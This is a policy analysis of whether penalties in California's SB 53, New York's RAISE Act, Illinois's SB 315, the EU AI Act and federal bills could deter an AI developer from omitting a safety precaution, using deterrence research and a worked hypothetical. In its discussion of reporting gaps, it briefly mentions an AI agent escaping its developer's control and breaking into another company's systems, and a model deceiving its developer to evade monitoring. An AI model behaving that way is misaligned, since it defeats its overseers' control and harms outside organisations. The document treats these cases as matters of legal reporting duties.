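Broader studies of whether punishment reduces corporate crime have found little evidence that it does. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies of laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and mixtures of these. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, was the only single approach that significantly reduced offending by companies, and its results varied with the type of study. Mixtures had a consistent effect on offending by both companies and individuals. The paper recommends combining several measures and suggests that consistent inspections work best with some cooperation or education.

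An earlier review by the same team, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), found only weak evidence of deterrence. Across ten results, the average correlation between punitive sanctions and lower company offending was 0.083, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.18. Across six results for mixtures of measures, the average was 0.114, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.22. Only the effect of mixtures is statistically significant, but the two estimates are so close that they provide little evidence that mixtures work better. Most of the studies could not rule out other explanations or establish that the punishment came before the change in behaviour. Studies of punitive sanctions that did not statistically control for other influences tended to find more deterrence, which suggests that some of the apparent effect had other causes.

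This evidence concerns penalties that authorities have imposed. Simpson and colleagues note that offenders are unlikely to be caught and that fines are often smaller than the harm. The theory predicts weak deterrence under those conditions, so the poor results do not refute it. Hardly anyone has tried a properly calculated fine, so the results also do not show that one would work.

Fines would matter less if investors and customers punished dangerous companies themselves. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, tested this by comparing the fall in a polluter's share price with its legal penalties. A fall larger than the penalties would suggest that investors also expected the company to lose business. The following figures come from a summary with the same title by Mirova, an asset manager. The study covered 478 violations from 1980 to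 2000 and measured share prices over the two days around the first press report. When the press first reported an allegation, the company's value fell by 1.69% on average. In the 148 cases with data on penalties, the legal penalties averaged 2.26% of market value, but the loss in share value averaged only 0.62%. After leaving out cases that the press first reported at settlement, the researchers attributed about a fifth of the loss to reputation, but that share was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

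In *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (2019), Brady, Evans and Wehrly repeated the analysis and confirmed the result. They also found no significant reputational penalty in more recent data. Average legal penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the companies' market value.

By contrast, Mirova reports that in earlier work by the same researchers, lost reputation accounted for over 90% of the cost to companies that committed fraud. Fraud harms people who trade with the company and can stop doing so, while pollution mostly harms outsiders. Most people who died in an AI-assisted outbreak would be outsiders too. A frontier developer might still lose customers who feared that its model was unreliable or that a regulator would withdraw it. But the evidence from pollution gives legislators little reason to expect the market to make up for a fine that is too small.

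### The case against very large fines

Very large penalties can stop useful work. *Penalizing Punitive Damages* (Calandrillo, 2010) warns that enormous punitive damages based only on how offensive the conduct was can deter too much and raise prices. A developer facing such penalties might withdraw a model that helps many people because a few could misuse it.

The danger of a conduct-based fine comes mainly from mistakes and vague rules. A developer that takes the named precaution owes nothing, so it should worry about the size of the fine only if it fears being penalized wrongly. If a compliant developer in the invented case were wrongly fined one year in ten, a $3 billion fine would cost it $300 million a year on average, and a $30 billion fine would cost it $3 billion a year, or 15% of its revenue. Developers also take excessive precautions when they cannot tell how much a regulator will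 consider enough. Legislators can address both problems by making the rule clear and giving companies a quick way to appeal. They should also give credit for fines paid elsewhere, because a developer that sells worldwide could otherwise pay several governments in full for the same omission.

Another objection is that the wrong people pay. Polinsky and Shavell observe that punitive damages against a corporation often punish its shareholders and customers, while the employees at fault escape. This objection is serious if the aim is to condemn, but weaker if the aim is to deter, because the shareholders would have kept the savings from the omitted precaution and a fine gives them a reason to appoint more careful managers. Higher prices are also partly intended, since they make customers bear the cost of a product's risks. It is harder to justify making blameless employees lose their jobs. A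 fine may also fail to control managers, who can lose at most their pay and savings, which is an argument for holding some of them personally liable.

Concealment is harder to deal with, because larger fines make it more valuable. Suppose the developer in the invented case can hide evidence and so cut its chance of a fine from one half to one quarter. This cuts its expected fines by $250 million a year if the fine is $1 billion and by $750 million if it is $3 billion. The larger fine is still the better deterrent. After the concealment, the expected cost of a $1 billion fine is $250 million, so the developer gains by omitting the $500 million precaution unless hiding the evidence costs at least $250 million. The expected cost of a $3 billion fine is $750 million, so the precaution is cheaper.

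Shapira and Zingales argue that lawsuits, regulation and reputation all failed to stop DuPont's pollution partly because the company controlled most of the information. A frontier developer has similar control over what outsiders learn about its models.

A discount for companies that report their own violations would help. If the fine is $3 billion and the chance of detection is 50%, a developer that stays silent expects to pay $1.5 billion on average. If the fine for those that come forward is slightly below $1.5 billion, reporting is cheaper, and the violation still costs the developer almost as much as before. The law should also set a heavier penalty for destroying evidence or misleading inspectors. Otherwise, a company that already faces the maximum penalty for its original violation has nothing more to lose by covering it up.

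### Legal ceilings

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids excessive fines. The leading case on what counts as excessive is *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it, and the government sought to keep all of it. The money was lawfully his, and he meant to repay a debt with it. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that taking the whole sum would be "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of his offence, which had caused the government little harm.

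A developer fined $3 billion for an omission that hurt nobody would rely on *Bajakajian*. The regulator would answer that failing to report cash, the offence in that case, puts nobody's life at risk, while omitting the precaution added $1.5 billion of expected harm each year. It is uncertain how much weight a court would give to a harm that did not happen. But under *Bajakajian*, judges should respect the legislature's view of how serious an offence is, so legislators can write into the statute what the precaution is for, what it costs, how much harm it should prevent and how often violators are likely to escape. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the ban on excessive fines protects corporations, but a careful drafter would assume that it does. Since 2019 the ban has clearly applied to the states too.

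Punitive damages in private lawsuits fall under a different limit, which the Supreme Court derives from the Due Process Clause. In *State Farm v. Campbell*, the Court rejected the $145 million award and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio to compensatory damages would be constitutional. It also suggested that when compensatory damages are substantial, punitive damages may have to be no larger. In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), about the Exxon Valdez oil spill, it set a maximum ratio of 1 to 1 for maritime cases, based partly on the median ratio in past verdicts. Hersch and Viscusi argue in *Punitive Damages by Numbers* that this way of choosing a ceiling has no sound scientific basis.

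The formula for punitive damages shows when these ratios prevent full deterrence. If victims recover all their losses, a ratio of 9 to 1 allows full deterrence as long as the injurer has at least a 10% chance of having to pay. A ratio of 1 to 1 allows it only if the chance is at least 50%, which is the chance in the invented case. Calandrillo criticises the court for tying punitive damages to how wicked the conduct was, when deterrence requires them whenever a defendant has previously escaped liability, even if it did nothing outrageous.

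The ratios limit punitive damages more than they appear to, because courts award much less for a death than the value of a statistical life. Suppose victims in the invented case won only $300 billion of their $2 trillion loss. Bringing the total to $4 trillion would take punitive damages more than 12 times that award, which exceeds even the single-digit limit. The developer could not pay a tenth of the total, so in a catastrophe its assets would run out long before damages reached the constitutional limit.

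European Union law sets a minimum for penalties as well as a ceiling. The EU's AI Act, like many other EU laws, requires penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The phrase goes back to a 1989 judgment against Greece for failing to act against people who passed off Yugoslav maize as Greek to avoid an import levy. In a 2004 opinion on Italian false-accounting law, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, wrote that whether a penalty is dissuasive depends on its likelihood as well as its size. The opinion did not bind the court, but it follows the same logic as dividing by the chance of having to pay. By that logic, if violators had an even chance of escaping, a $600 million fine for omitting the $500 million precaution in the invented case would not be dissuasive. Proportionality forbids penalties that go further than their purpose requires.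 A regulator could defend a fine slightly above $1 billion as the least that would work, but it would have more trouble defending $30 billion unless it could show that 19 violators in 20 escape.

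## Measuring current and proposed AI penalties against the harm

The developer in the invented case saves $500 million a year by omitting the precaution and has an even chance of escaping a fine, so only a fine above $1 billion for each year of omission would change its decision. The AI laws of California, New York, Illinois and the European Union do not clearly allow a fine that large for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The state laws cap fines at $1 million to $3 million per violation, and the EU could fine this developer at most $600 million.

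### Laws already passed

SB 53's penalty clause (California *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*) applies only to large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Only the state attorney general can sue for the fine. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, according to the statute's text in AGORA. They must publish a basic report on each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the clause sets no fine for them if they fail to do so.

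The New York Legislature first passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with a penalty clause, *§ 1422*, that allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one, along with court orders against the developer. The amended clause, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It lowers the fines to $1 million and $3 million and no longer mentions court orders. Victims cannot sue under the Act, and a developer may argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm.

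Illinois adopted the same amounts in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and added a fine for failing to hire an independent auditor each year. Large developers do not have to adopt a safety framework or undergo an audit until 2028, so in the first year the state can fine them only for lapses such as a misleading statement or an unreported incident.

A separate Illinois rule bars large developers from building or running a frontier model in the state unless they file a statement identifying the company, its main owners and its contacts. The fine is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

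Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. The Act also requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so the Commission could fine a developer for omitting a precaution it had never promised to take. California's attorney general could not do this under SB 53.

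| Law | Maximum fine | What triggers it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | A missing or deficient document, a misleading statement about risk, an unreported incident, or a breach of the developer's own safety framework | State attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same lapses as in California | State attorney general |
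| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same lapses, or a missing audit | State attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315, disclosure rule | $1,000 a day | A missing or false disclosure statement | State emergency management agency |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | An intentional or negligent breach of the rules on general-purpose models, or a refusal to give the Commission information or access | European Commission |

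### Catastrophe thresholds

California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a catastrophe at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Illinois copied this threshold, and *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in Congress published by Rep. Trahan's office, uses the same numbers. SB 53 originally set the threshold at 100 people, but a State Assembly committee lowered it to 50. The EU's AI Act has no numerical threshold and refers instead to risks that can spread widely and have a significant effect on the EU market or on matters such as public health and safety.

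The threshold in the three state laws determines which risks a developer has to plan for, but crossing it does not raise the fine. The hypothetical outbreak kills 2,000 times as many people as the threshold requires, yet none of the laws makes a developer pay a fine for the outbreak itself. If the attorney general proved that the developer had broken its safety framework, a court might consider the violation severe because of the deaths, but the same maximum fine would apply.

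SB 53's wording may also exclude some large losses. The law counts "damage to, or loss of, property", and a late amendment excludes falls in the value of shares. The attack on a payments system that Lloyd's modelled would cost trillions of dollars in lost output, but it might not meet the threshold because lost sales are not obviously lost property. An earlier draft of SB 53 counted damage to "rights in money or property" and covered a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as a single incident. Under the final text, a developer could argue that ten related cyberattacks costing $300 million each fall below the threshold, even though together they cost $3 billion.

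### Bills in Congress

Several federal bills would fine companies by the day. A bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would set the fine at $250,000 per violation per day, or about $91 million for a violation that lasts a year. The FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million a year, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Representative Lori Trahan's office. The summary describes the July 2026 version of the bill, which Trahan has since revised.

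Two other bills set a minimum fine, which would stop a regulator from settling for a token amount. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes another Warner bill, from July 2026, that would require companies to let the National Security Agency test their models. A company that refused could be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available without the guidance from that testing. An earlier Senate bill would have fined developers at least $1 million a day for refusing to join a federal evaluation programme or for releasing a model without complying. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* called this fine "high enough to bite even the sector's largest companies".

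The hypothetical developer takes in about $55 million a day, so the $1 million minimum penalty is less than 2% of its daily revenue. More importantly, the precaution costs about $1.4 million a day, so the developer would save money by omitting it even if it paid the minimum penalty every day.

Two further proposals rely less on fines. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability would grow with the damage, unlike the fines in the state laws. But it might not cover the hypothetical outbreak, because the model in that case does what a criminal asks.

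Congress could also weaken the state laws. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026, would place a three-year restriction on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft has its own penalties, but if Congress blocked the state fines without an equivalent, developers could owe less than they do now.

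### The amounts in the invented case

The next table compares the maximum fines with the invented harm of $2 trillion and with the $1 billion fine that would deter the omission. The maximums are for an omission that counts as one violation lasting a year. The last column gives the annual saving above which breaking the rule would be profitable for a developer with an even chance of having to pay.

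| Penalty | Maximum for one violation lasting a year | Fraction of the $2 trillion harm | Share of the $1 billion fine | Largest yearly saving it outweighs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, or a first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | 1 in 2 million | 0.1% | $0.5 million |
| Later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 1 in 670,000 | 0.3% | $1.5 million |
| Later violation under the RAISE Act as first passed | $30 million | 1 in 67,000 | 3% | $15 million |
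| Schatz–Warner bill | $91 million | 1 in 22,000 | 9% | $46 million |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | $365 million | 1 in 5,500 | 37% | $183 million |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 1 in 3,300 | 60% | $300 million |

A conduct-based fine can deter even if it is a tiny fraction of the $2 trillion harm, so it is fairer to compare the fines with $1 billion. Every fine in the table is below that amount.

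The EU's maximum fine of $600 million comes closest to deterring the omission, which saves the developer $500 million. It would do so if the developer had more than an 83% chance of having to pay, so better inspection could make the existing fine large enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, the $365 million fine for a single violation is less than the developer saves, so it would not deter the omission even if the developer were certain to be caught. Waiting longer to impose the fine would not help, because the daily fine grows more slowly than the savings.

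A ceiling based on revenue also has little connection with how dangerous a model is. The EU's 3% ceiling would be about $1 billion for a company with $33 billion in revenue but about $18 million for one with $600 million, even if their models created the same risk and needed the same precaution. The Commission must consider how long a breach lasted when it sets a fine, but a longer breach doesn't raise the ceiling. If it found the invented developer's omission only after ten years and punished it as a single breach, it could fine the developer at most $600 million, though the developer would have saved $5 billion.

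Article 101 of the AI Act requires fines to be dissuasive. By Advocate General Kokott's reasoning, even the largest fine the Commission could impose on this developer would not be dissuasive, because the developer has a 50% chance of escaping it.

### What "per violation" could mean

All these figures assume one violation, but SB 53 does not define "violation." If a developer runs five models without a promised safeguard for a year, the attorney general could argue that it has broken the law once, five times (once per model), or 1,825 times (once per model per day). How violations are counted can affect the total penalty more than the dollar amount in the statute.

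The table shows the maximum fine under four ways of counting a year-long omission. The numbers of models and requests are invented. The last column assumes that every violation after the first counts as "later", even if the attorney general brings them all in one lawsuit.

| What counts as one violation | Violations in a year | Maximum in California | Maximum in New York or Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
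| The decision to omit the safeguard | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each model released without it | 5 | $5 million | $13 million |
| Each day without it | 365 | $365 million | $1.09 billion |
| Each dangerous request that it would have blocked | 10,000 | $10 billion | $30 billion |

If courts counted each day as a separate violation, New York and Illinois could fine the developer just enough to deter the omission. If they counted the decision as a single violation, the fine would be about a thousandth as large. The developer and the attorney general would therefore have reason to dispute what counts as one violation.

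SB 53 penalises a developer that fails to publish "a compliant document", so a framework that leaves out three required topics is probably one violation, not three. Unreported incidents are also easy to count. The last trigger, failing to comply with the developer's own framework, is harder because there is no obvious way to divide a broken safety promise into separate violations. It is also the trigger most likely to cover the omitted precaution.

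California courts have sometimes counted violations in ways that allow large total fines. California's *Business and Professions Code section 17536* sets a fine of up to $2,500 for each violation of the state's advertising rules. In *People v. Superior Court* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person to whom the sellers had made false statements. This method makes sense when the maximum is $2,500 per violation, but SB 53's maximum is $1 million. If a million people read a misleading safety statement on a developer's website, the same method would allow a fine of $1 trillion. A judge would probably look for a way to count fewer violations, and the developer could also invoke the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

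Other statutes suggest that legislators specify daily penalties when they want them. California's Financial Code section 5310 has a basic maximum of $1 million, like SB 53, but allows up to $1 million a day for a continuing violation, capped at $5 million. Illinois's SB 315 sets a daily penalty for a missing disclosure statement but does not mention days in its main penalty clause, and a developer's lawyers would argue that the difference was deliberate.

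Legislators can also let a violation's duration increase the fine without counting it as more violations. California's antitrust law allows up to $1 million for each violation, and *Business and Professions Code section 16755.1* requires the court to consider the number of violations, how persistent the misconduct was and how long it lasted. The only factor SB 53 lists is "the severity of the violation". An attorney general could argue that a year-long omission is more severe than a brief one, but the fine for one violation still could not exceed $1 million.

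Drafters can settle the matter in one sentence, for example by making each day that a developer operates a model without a required safeguard a separate violation for that model. To deter the omission in the invented case, the maximum penalty would then have to be about $2.75 million a day, or slightly more than $1 billion a year. The developer would also know in advance what it risks, and a court might be more willing to uphold a large total that the legislature had plainly intended.

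### Fines for broken promises

These laws fine a developer for failing to publish, report or keep its word, so their supporters can fairly answer that the fines were never meant to match the cost of a disaster. In a September 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 "very light-touch" and said it requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks but doesn't prescribe any standard.

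This defence works well for missing documents. Anyone can check whether a developer has published its framework, so detection is almost certain, and writing the document costs a company of this size very little. A $1 million fine probably exceeds anything the developer could gain by not publishing it.

The defence is weaker for concealed incidents, because outsiders may never learn of them and reporting them could delay a release or frighten customers. If reporting cost the hypothetical developer one day's revenue, it would lose about $55 million, compared with $500,000 in expected fines if it stayed silent and had an even chance of being caught.

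The defense that the law is a transparency measure is weakest for broken safety commitments. A large developer must comply with its own framework, so failing to take a promised precaution is a violation. That precaution may cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but the maximum fine for skipping it is $1 million, the same as for a late report. The defense does not explain why the two violations should have the same maximum.

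The rule also rewards developers that promise less. If the invented developer's framework never mentions the precaution, the developer owes nothing under this trigger for failing to take it. If the framework does mention it, the developer can revise the framework to remove it, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Public disclosure might still embarrass a company that weakened its commitments. In its earlier analysis, *SB 53* (July 2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection hoped that disclosure checked by outside experts would start a "race to the top". But the studies of pollution found that companies that mainly harmed outsiders suffered little reputational loss in the market, so drafters should not depend on embarrassment alone.

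### Incidents that SB 53 does not cover

A law meant to inform the state should at least require developers to report near misses, but SB 53 mostly does not. When an incident involving OpenAI came to light in July 2026, California said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold.

The reason is the final text's definition of a critical safety incident. A developer must report the theft or alteration of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), or a loss of control over a model, only if it causes death or bodily injury. The developer must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, provided the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

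If an AI agent escaped its developer's control and broke into another company's computers, the developer would not have to report this as a loss of control unless someone was hurt. The draft that the Assembly committee considered in July 2025 would have required a report if the agent had damaged property, and also for any unauthorised access to model weights. The committee's amendments would have added a report whenever a model first crossed a danger threshold in its developer's safety plan. Legislators removed or narrowed all of these requirements before passing the bill.

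An example in the committee's September analysis shows how much they took out. The committee said that developers who found that their model had helped somebody make a biological weapon would have to alert law enforcement at once. On a literal reading of the final text, that discovery is not a critical incident if nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived its developer. In the hypothetical case, the developer could discover that a customer had used its model to make a dangerous virus, tell nobody, and owe no fine for failing to report it. If the virus later escaped, the developer would have to report it only once it caused harm. SB 315 repeats the definition almost word for word, so Illinois has the same gap, although developers there must report within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days.

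The other triggers for a penalty still apply when an incident is not reportable. In September 2026 a watchdog group alleged a separate breach of SB 53. If a court accepted the allegation, the fine for one violation could not exceed $1 million. A developer that promised in its framework to report near misses would also violate the statute by failing to report them, but the statute does not require developers to make that promise.

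Raising the maximum fine would not help with incidents outside the definition, because companies can be fined only for violations. Drafters could cover such incidents by requiring reports of specific events, such as the theft of model weights, an agent's unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems, or strong evidence that a user is building a weapon, even if no one has been hurt.

### Why the amounts fell

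California legislators first proposed much larger fines in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* says the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum fine for the cheapest of them would have been about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The RAISE Act as first passed set the same two maximums regardless of training cost.

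According to the Assembly committee, SB 1047 would have fined a developer only if its model caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. Suppose the invented developer's model cost $1 billion to train. After the outbreak, the fine for a first offence could be $100 million. But the outbreak has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, and the developer has a 50% chance of escaping the penalty, so the expected fine is $50,000 a year. Taking the precaution would cost $500 million and reduce the expected fine by $37,500 a year. To deter the developer from skipping the precaution, the bill would have had to rely on its other provisions, which required safeguards and audits and let the attorney general seek court orders and punitive damages.

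Training cost is also a poor guide to danger. As developers learn to train capable models with less computing power, a fine based on that cost shrinks while the possible harm stays the same. Newsom made a related objection in his veto message. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill targeted, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", and did not object to large penalties as such.

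Industry groups had also objected to SB 1047's focus on large developers. In a joint letter on SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet repeated that small companies can build risky models too, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also wanted the law to make clear that a developer is not responsible for a model that an unrelated company has substantially modified. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued SB 1047.

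The version of SB 53 that reached the Assembly committee in July 2025 left the penalty amounts blank. The committee filled them in with a scale that depended on what the developer knew and how much danger it created. In September, legislators replaced the scale with a single maximum.

| Violation | Maximum in July 2025 | Maximum in the final law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, without a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation | $1 million |
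| Knowing without such a risk, or unknowing with it | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing and with such a risk, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing and with such a risk, each later time | $10 million | $1 million |

The cut from $10 million to $1 million therefore lowered the maximum fine only for developers that knowingly created serious danger more than once. The maximum for a late document rose a hundredfold. The committee listed the lower top figure among the changes legislators made to answer the bill's opponents, but the new structure drew another objection from them. In their letter, the three industry groups called $1 million for "a possible paperwork error" excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. Their objection to the structure was reasonable, although the attorney general would still have to show that a paperwork error was severe enough to deserve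 a fine near the maximum.

The September amendments also removed independent audits, which were due to begin in 2030. This may have weakened deterrence more than lowering the maximum fine did. An auditor who sees a developer's internal records is more likely to discover a missing safeguard, and any fine deters more when violations are more likely to be detected.

New York lowered the fines in its RAISE Act as it brought the law closer to California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that negotiators replaced much of the act with language similar to California's. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* presents the lower fines as part of that alignment. Similar rules make compliance easier for a company that operates in both states. That is a good reason for the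 states to require the same documents, but it does not explain why they should settle on the lower of the two fines for failing to produce them.

Illinois then adopted New York's reduced amounts in a law that OpenAI and Anthropic supported. At the July 2026 signing, state Attorney General Kwame Raoul said that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", but called it a beginning, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* (2026).

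The Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, and allied groups answered the charge of excess by writing that the bill's requirements were minimal compared with what large companies already did voluntarily. If that remains true, a small fine may be enough, because obeying the law costs these companies almost nothing extra. But they may not keep doing it voluntarily. Anthropic warned in its letter of support that without the law, competition could push developers to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". To counter that pressure, a fine has to exceed what a developer gains by cutting its safety programme, which is $500 million a year for the hypothetical developer.

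Fines that rise with the seriousness of the violation could address both complaints. Legislators could keep the maximum fine for a late document at $10,000, give the company time to correct it, and set a far higher maximum for knowingly running a dangerous model without a required safeguard. California's July 2025 draft had this structure, but its top fine of $10 million per violation was only 1% of the fine required in the hypothetical case.

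## Checking whether the company could pay

Legislators could raise the maximum fine to match the harm without changing the company's behaviour. In the invented case, victims and the state could collect only $60 billion from the developer after the outbreak, or 3% of the $2 trillion in harm. A developer that considers only its own potential losses has no reason to take the other 97% into account.

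### The judgment-proof model

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled a company that can lower the chance of an accident by taking more care. The best level of care for society minimises this sum:

cost of care + chance of harm × harm

A company that is liable for all the harm but can't pay for all of it minimises a smaller sum:

cost of care + chance of harm × (harm or assets, whichever is smaller)

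In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment exactly like a $30,000 one, because either would take everything.

The developer in the invented case also has an even chance of escaping liability, so its expected payment each year is:

without the precaution: 1/1,000 × ½ × $60 billion = $30 million

with the precaution: 1/4,000 × ½ × $60 billion = $7.5 million

The precaution would cost the developer $500 million and save it $22.5 million, so the developer does not buy it, even though it would prevent $1.5 billion of expected harm a year.

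The model also applies to smaller safety measures. An extra $1 million of care is worthwhile for society if it cuts the yearly chance of the outbreak by at least 1 in 2 million, but the developer would want a cut of at least 1 in 30,000. In Shavell's model, companies with fewer assets take less care, and those with very few take none.

Such companies also do too much dangerous business. Shavell imagines an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses because it has only $100 million to lose. In the invented case, a model that does $2 billion of expected harm a year costs its developer only $30 million in expected liability, so the developer would release it for a yearly profit of $50 million.

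Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes a company liable only if it took too little care. Under strict liability, even a careful company pays for the accidents that still happen. If courts applying a negligence rule treated the precaution as proper care, taking it would save the developer the full $30 million. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had about $1 trillion to lose under negligence, or $1.33 trillion under strict liability.

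*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls the model too simple because it counts only a company's current assets and ignores future profits and anything its managers value besides money. The paper argues that the heads of OpenAI and xAI probably would not behave differently if they had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents, and that the race for market share distorts their decisions at least as much.

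Expected future profits add to what the invented developer's owners could lose, which is its whole market value of $300 billion. Even if every outbreak, traced or not, wiped out all $300 billion, the precaution would save the owners only $225 million a year on average, so the developer still would not buy it for financial reasons. Its managers might buy it because they do not want to help kill 100,000 people, but a legislator cannot count on that in a company afraid of falling behind its competitors.

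A developer's limited assets mostly weaken penalties that depend on the disaster, because the developer could still pay a conduct-based fine of $1 billion or $3 billion a year.

### Which AI companies could pay $20 billion

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a December 2025 paper whose author works for an AI insurer, considers which companies a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt. The paper uses $20 billion because that is roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover.

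Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, because each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. According to the paper, start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt, though Anthropic might avoid this by raising more money. OpenAI probably lacked the cash too, and its investors might respond to such a liability by putting in more money or trying to sell. xAI looked safer because it had a supercomputer and the backing of Elon Musk, the world's richest man.

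The paper used figures from the first half of 2025, and the largest start-ups have since grown enormously.

| Company | First half of 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Valued at about $60 billion | Valued at $1.5 trillion when it listed in November |
| OpenAI | Valued at $300 billion | Raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November |
| xAI | Valued at $80 billion | Part of SpaceX, which listed in June at $1.77 trillion |

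Anthropic could now pay $20 billion out of cash. Its October filing to go public showed $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the figure at $131 billion. The listing was due to raise roughly $79.4 billion more, and seven business partners agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026).

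But Anthropic has already promised much of this money. Tully counts $630 billion in contracts for computing capacity, and Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that, or $441 billion. That is almost twice its cash even after the share sales. The company can expect to meet these payments from revenue, which reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If a disaster drove its customers away, the payments would continue and the cash could run out quickly.

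OpenAI is in a weaker position, though it could probably still pay. It had just over $50 billion in total assets at the end of 2025, nearly half of it cash, and has since raised $122 billion (赵, 2026, *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元*). In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue reached $10 billion (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*), but it made an operating loss of more than $10.9 billion, after losing $10.1 billion the quarter before (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). A $20 billion liability would cost it about as much as its operating losses over those six months.

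Reported net losses are a poor guide to whether an AI company can pay. Anthropic's net loss was $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but most of it came from how the company accounted for notes that convert into shares. In the first half of the year, its operations brought in more cash than they used. OpenAI's net loss of about $38.5 billion for 2025 (Zitron, 2026, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*) also came mainly from an accounting charge. A regulator should look instead at the company's cash, its unavoidable payments and how long its revenue would last after a disaster.

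Paying $20 billion would still ruin a small developer. Mistral's yearly revenue was about $30 million in mid-2025 and Cohere's was about $100 million. Both were far below the $500 million threshold for SB 53's fines, so a law with this threshold exempts the developers least able to compensate victims.

The $20 billion liability in the test is also small compared with the damage from a catastrophe. The hypothetical outbreak does 100 times as much, which is more than Anthropic's market value when it listed. Even the technology groups had net assets of only hundreds of billions of dollars, so every developer in the paper would be judgment-proof against a liability that large.

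Higher valuations still help, because owners have more to lose. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion faced the same invented risk as the $300 billion developer, and its shareholders lost everything whenever investigators traced an outbreak to it. The precaution would save them about $560 million a year on average, slightly more than its $500 million cost. A very valuable company might therefore buy the precaution out of self-interest if its managers took the risk seriously and did not expect a rescue.

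### Who gets paid in bankruptcy

If a company cannot pay all its debts, the law decides who receives what is left. In a US liquidation under Chapter 7 of the Bankruptcy Code, the main groups come in this order:

| Order | Who receives money | Examples at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Secured lenders, from the assets pledged to them | A bank that lent money against computer chips |
| 2 | People owed the costs of the bankruptcy, then some wages and taxes | Lawyers, recent employees, tax authorities |
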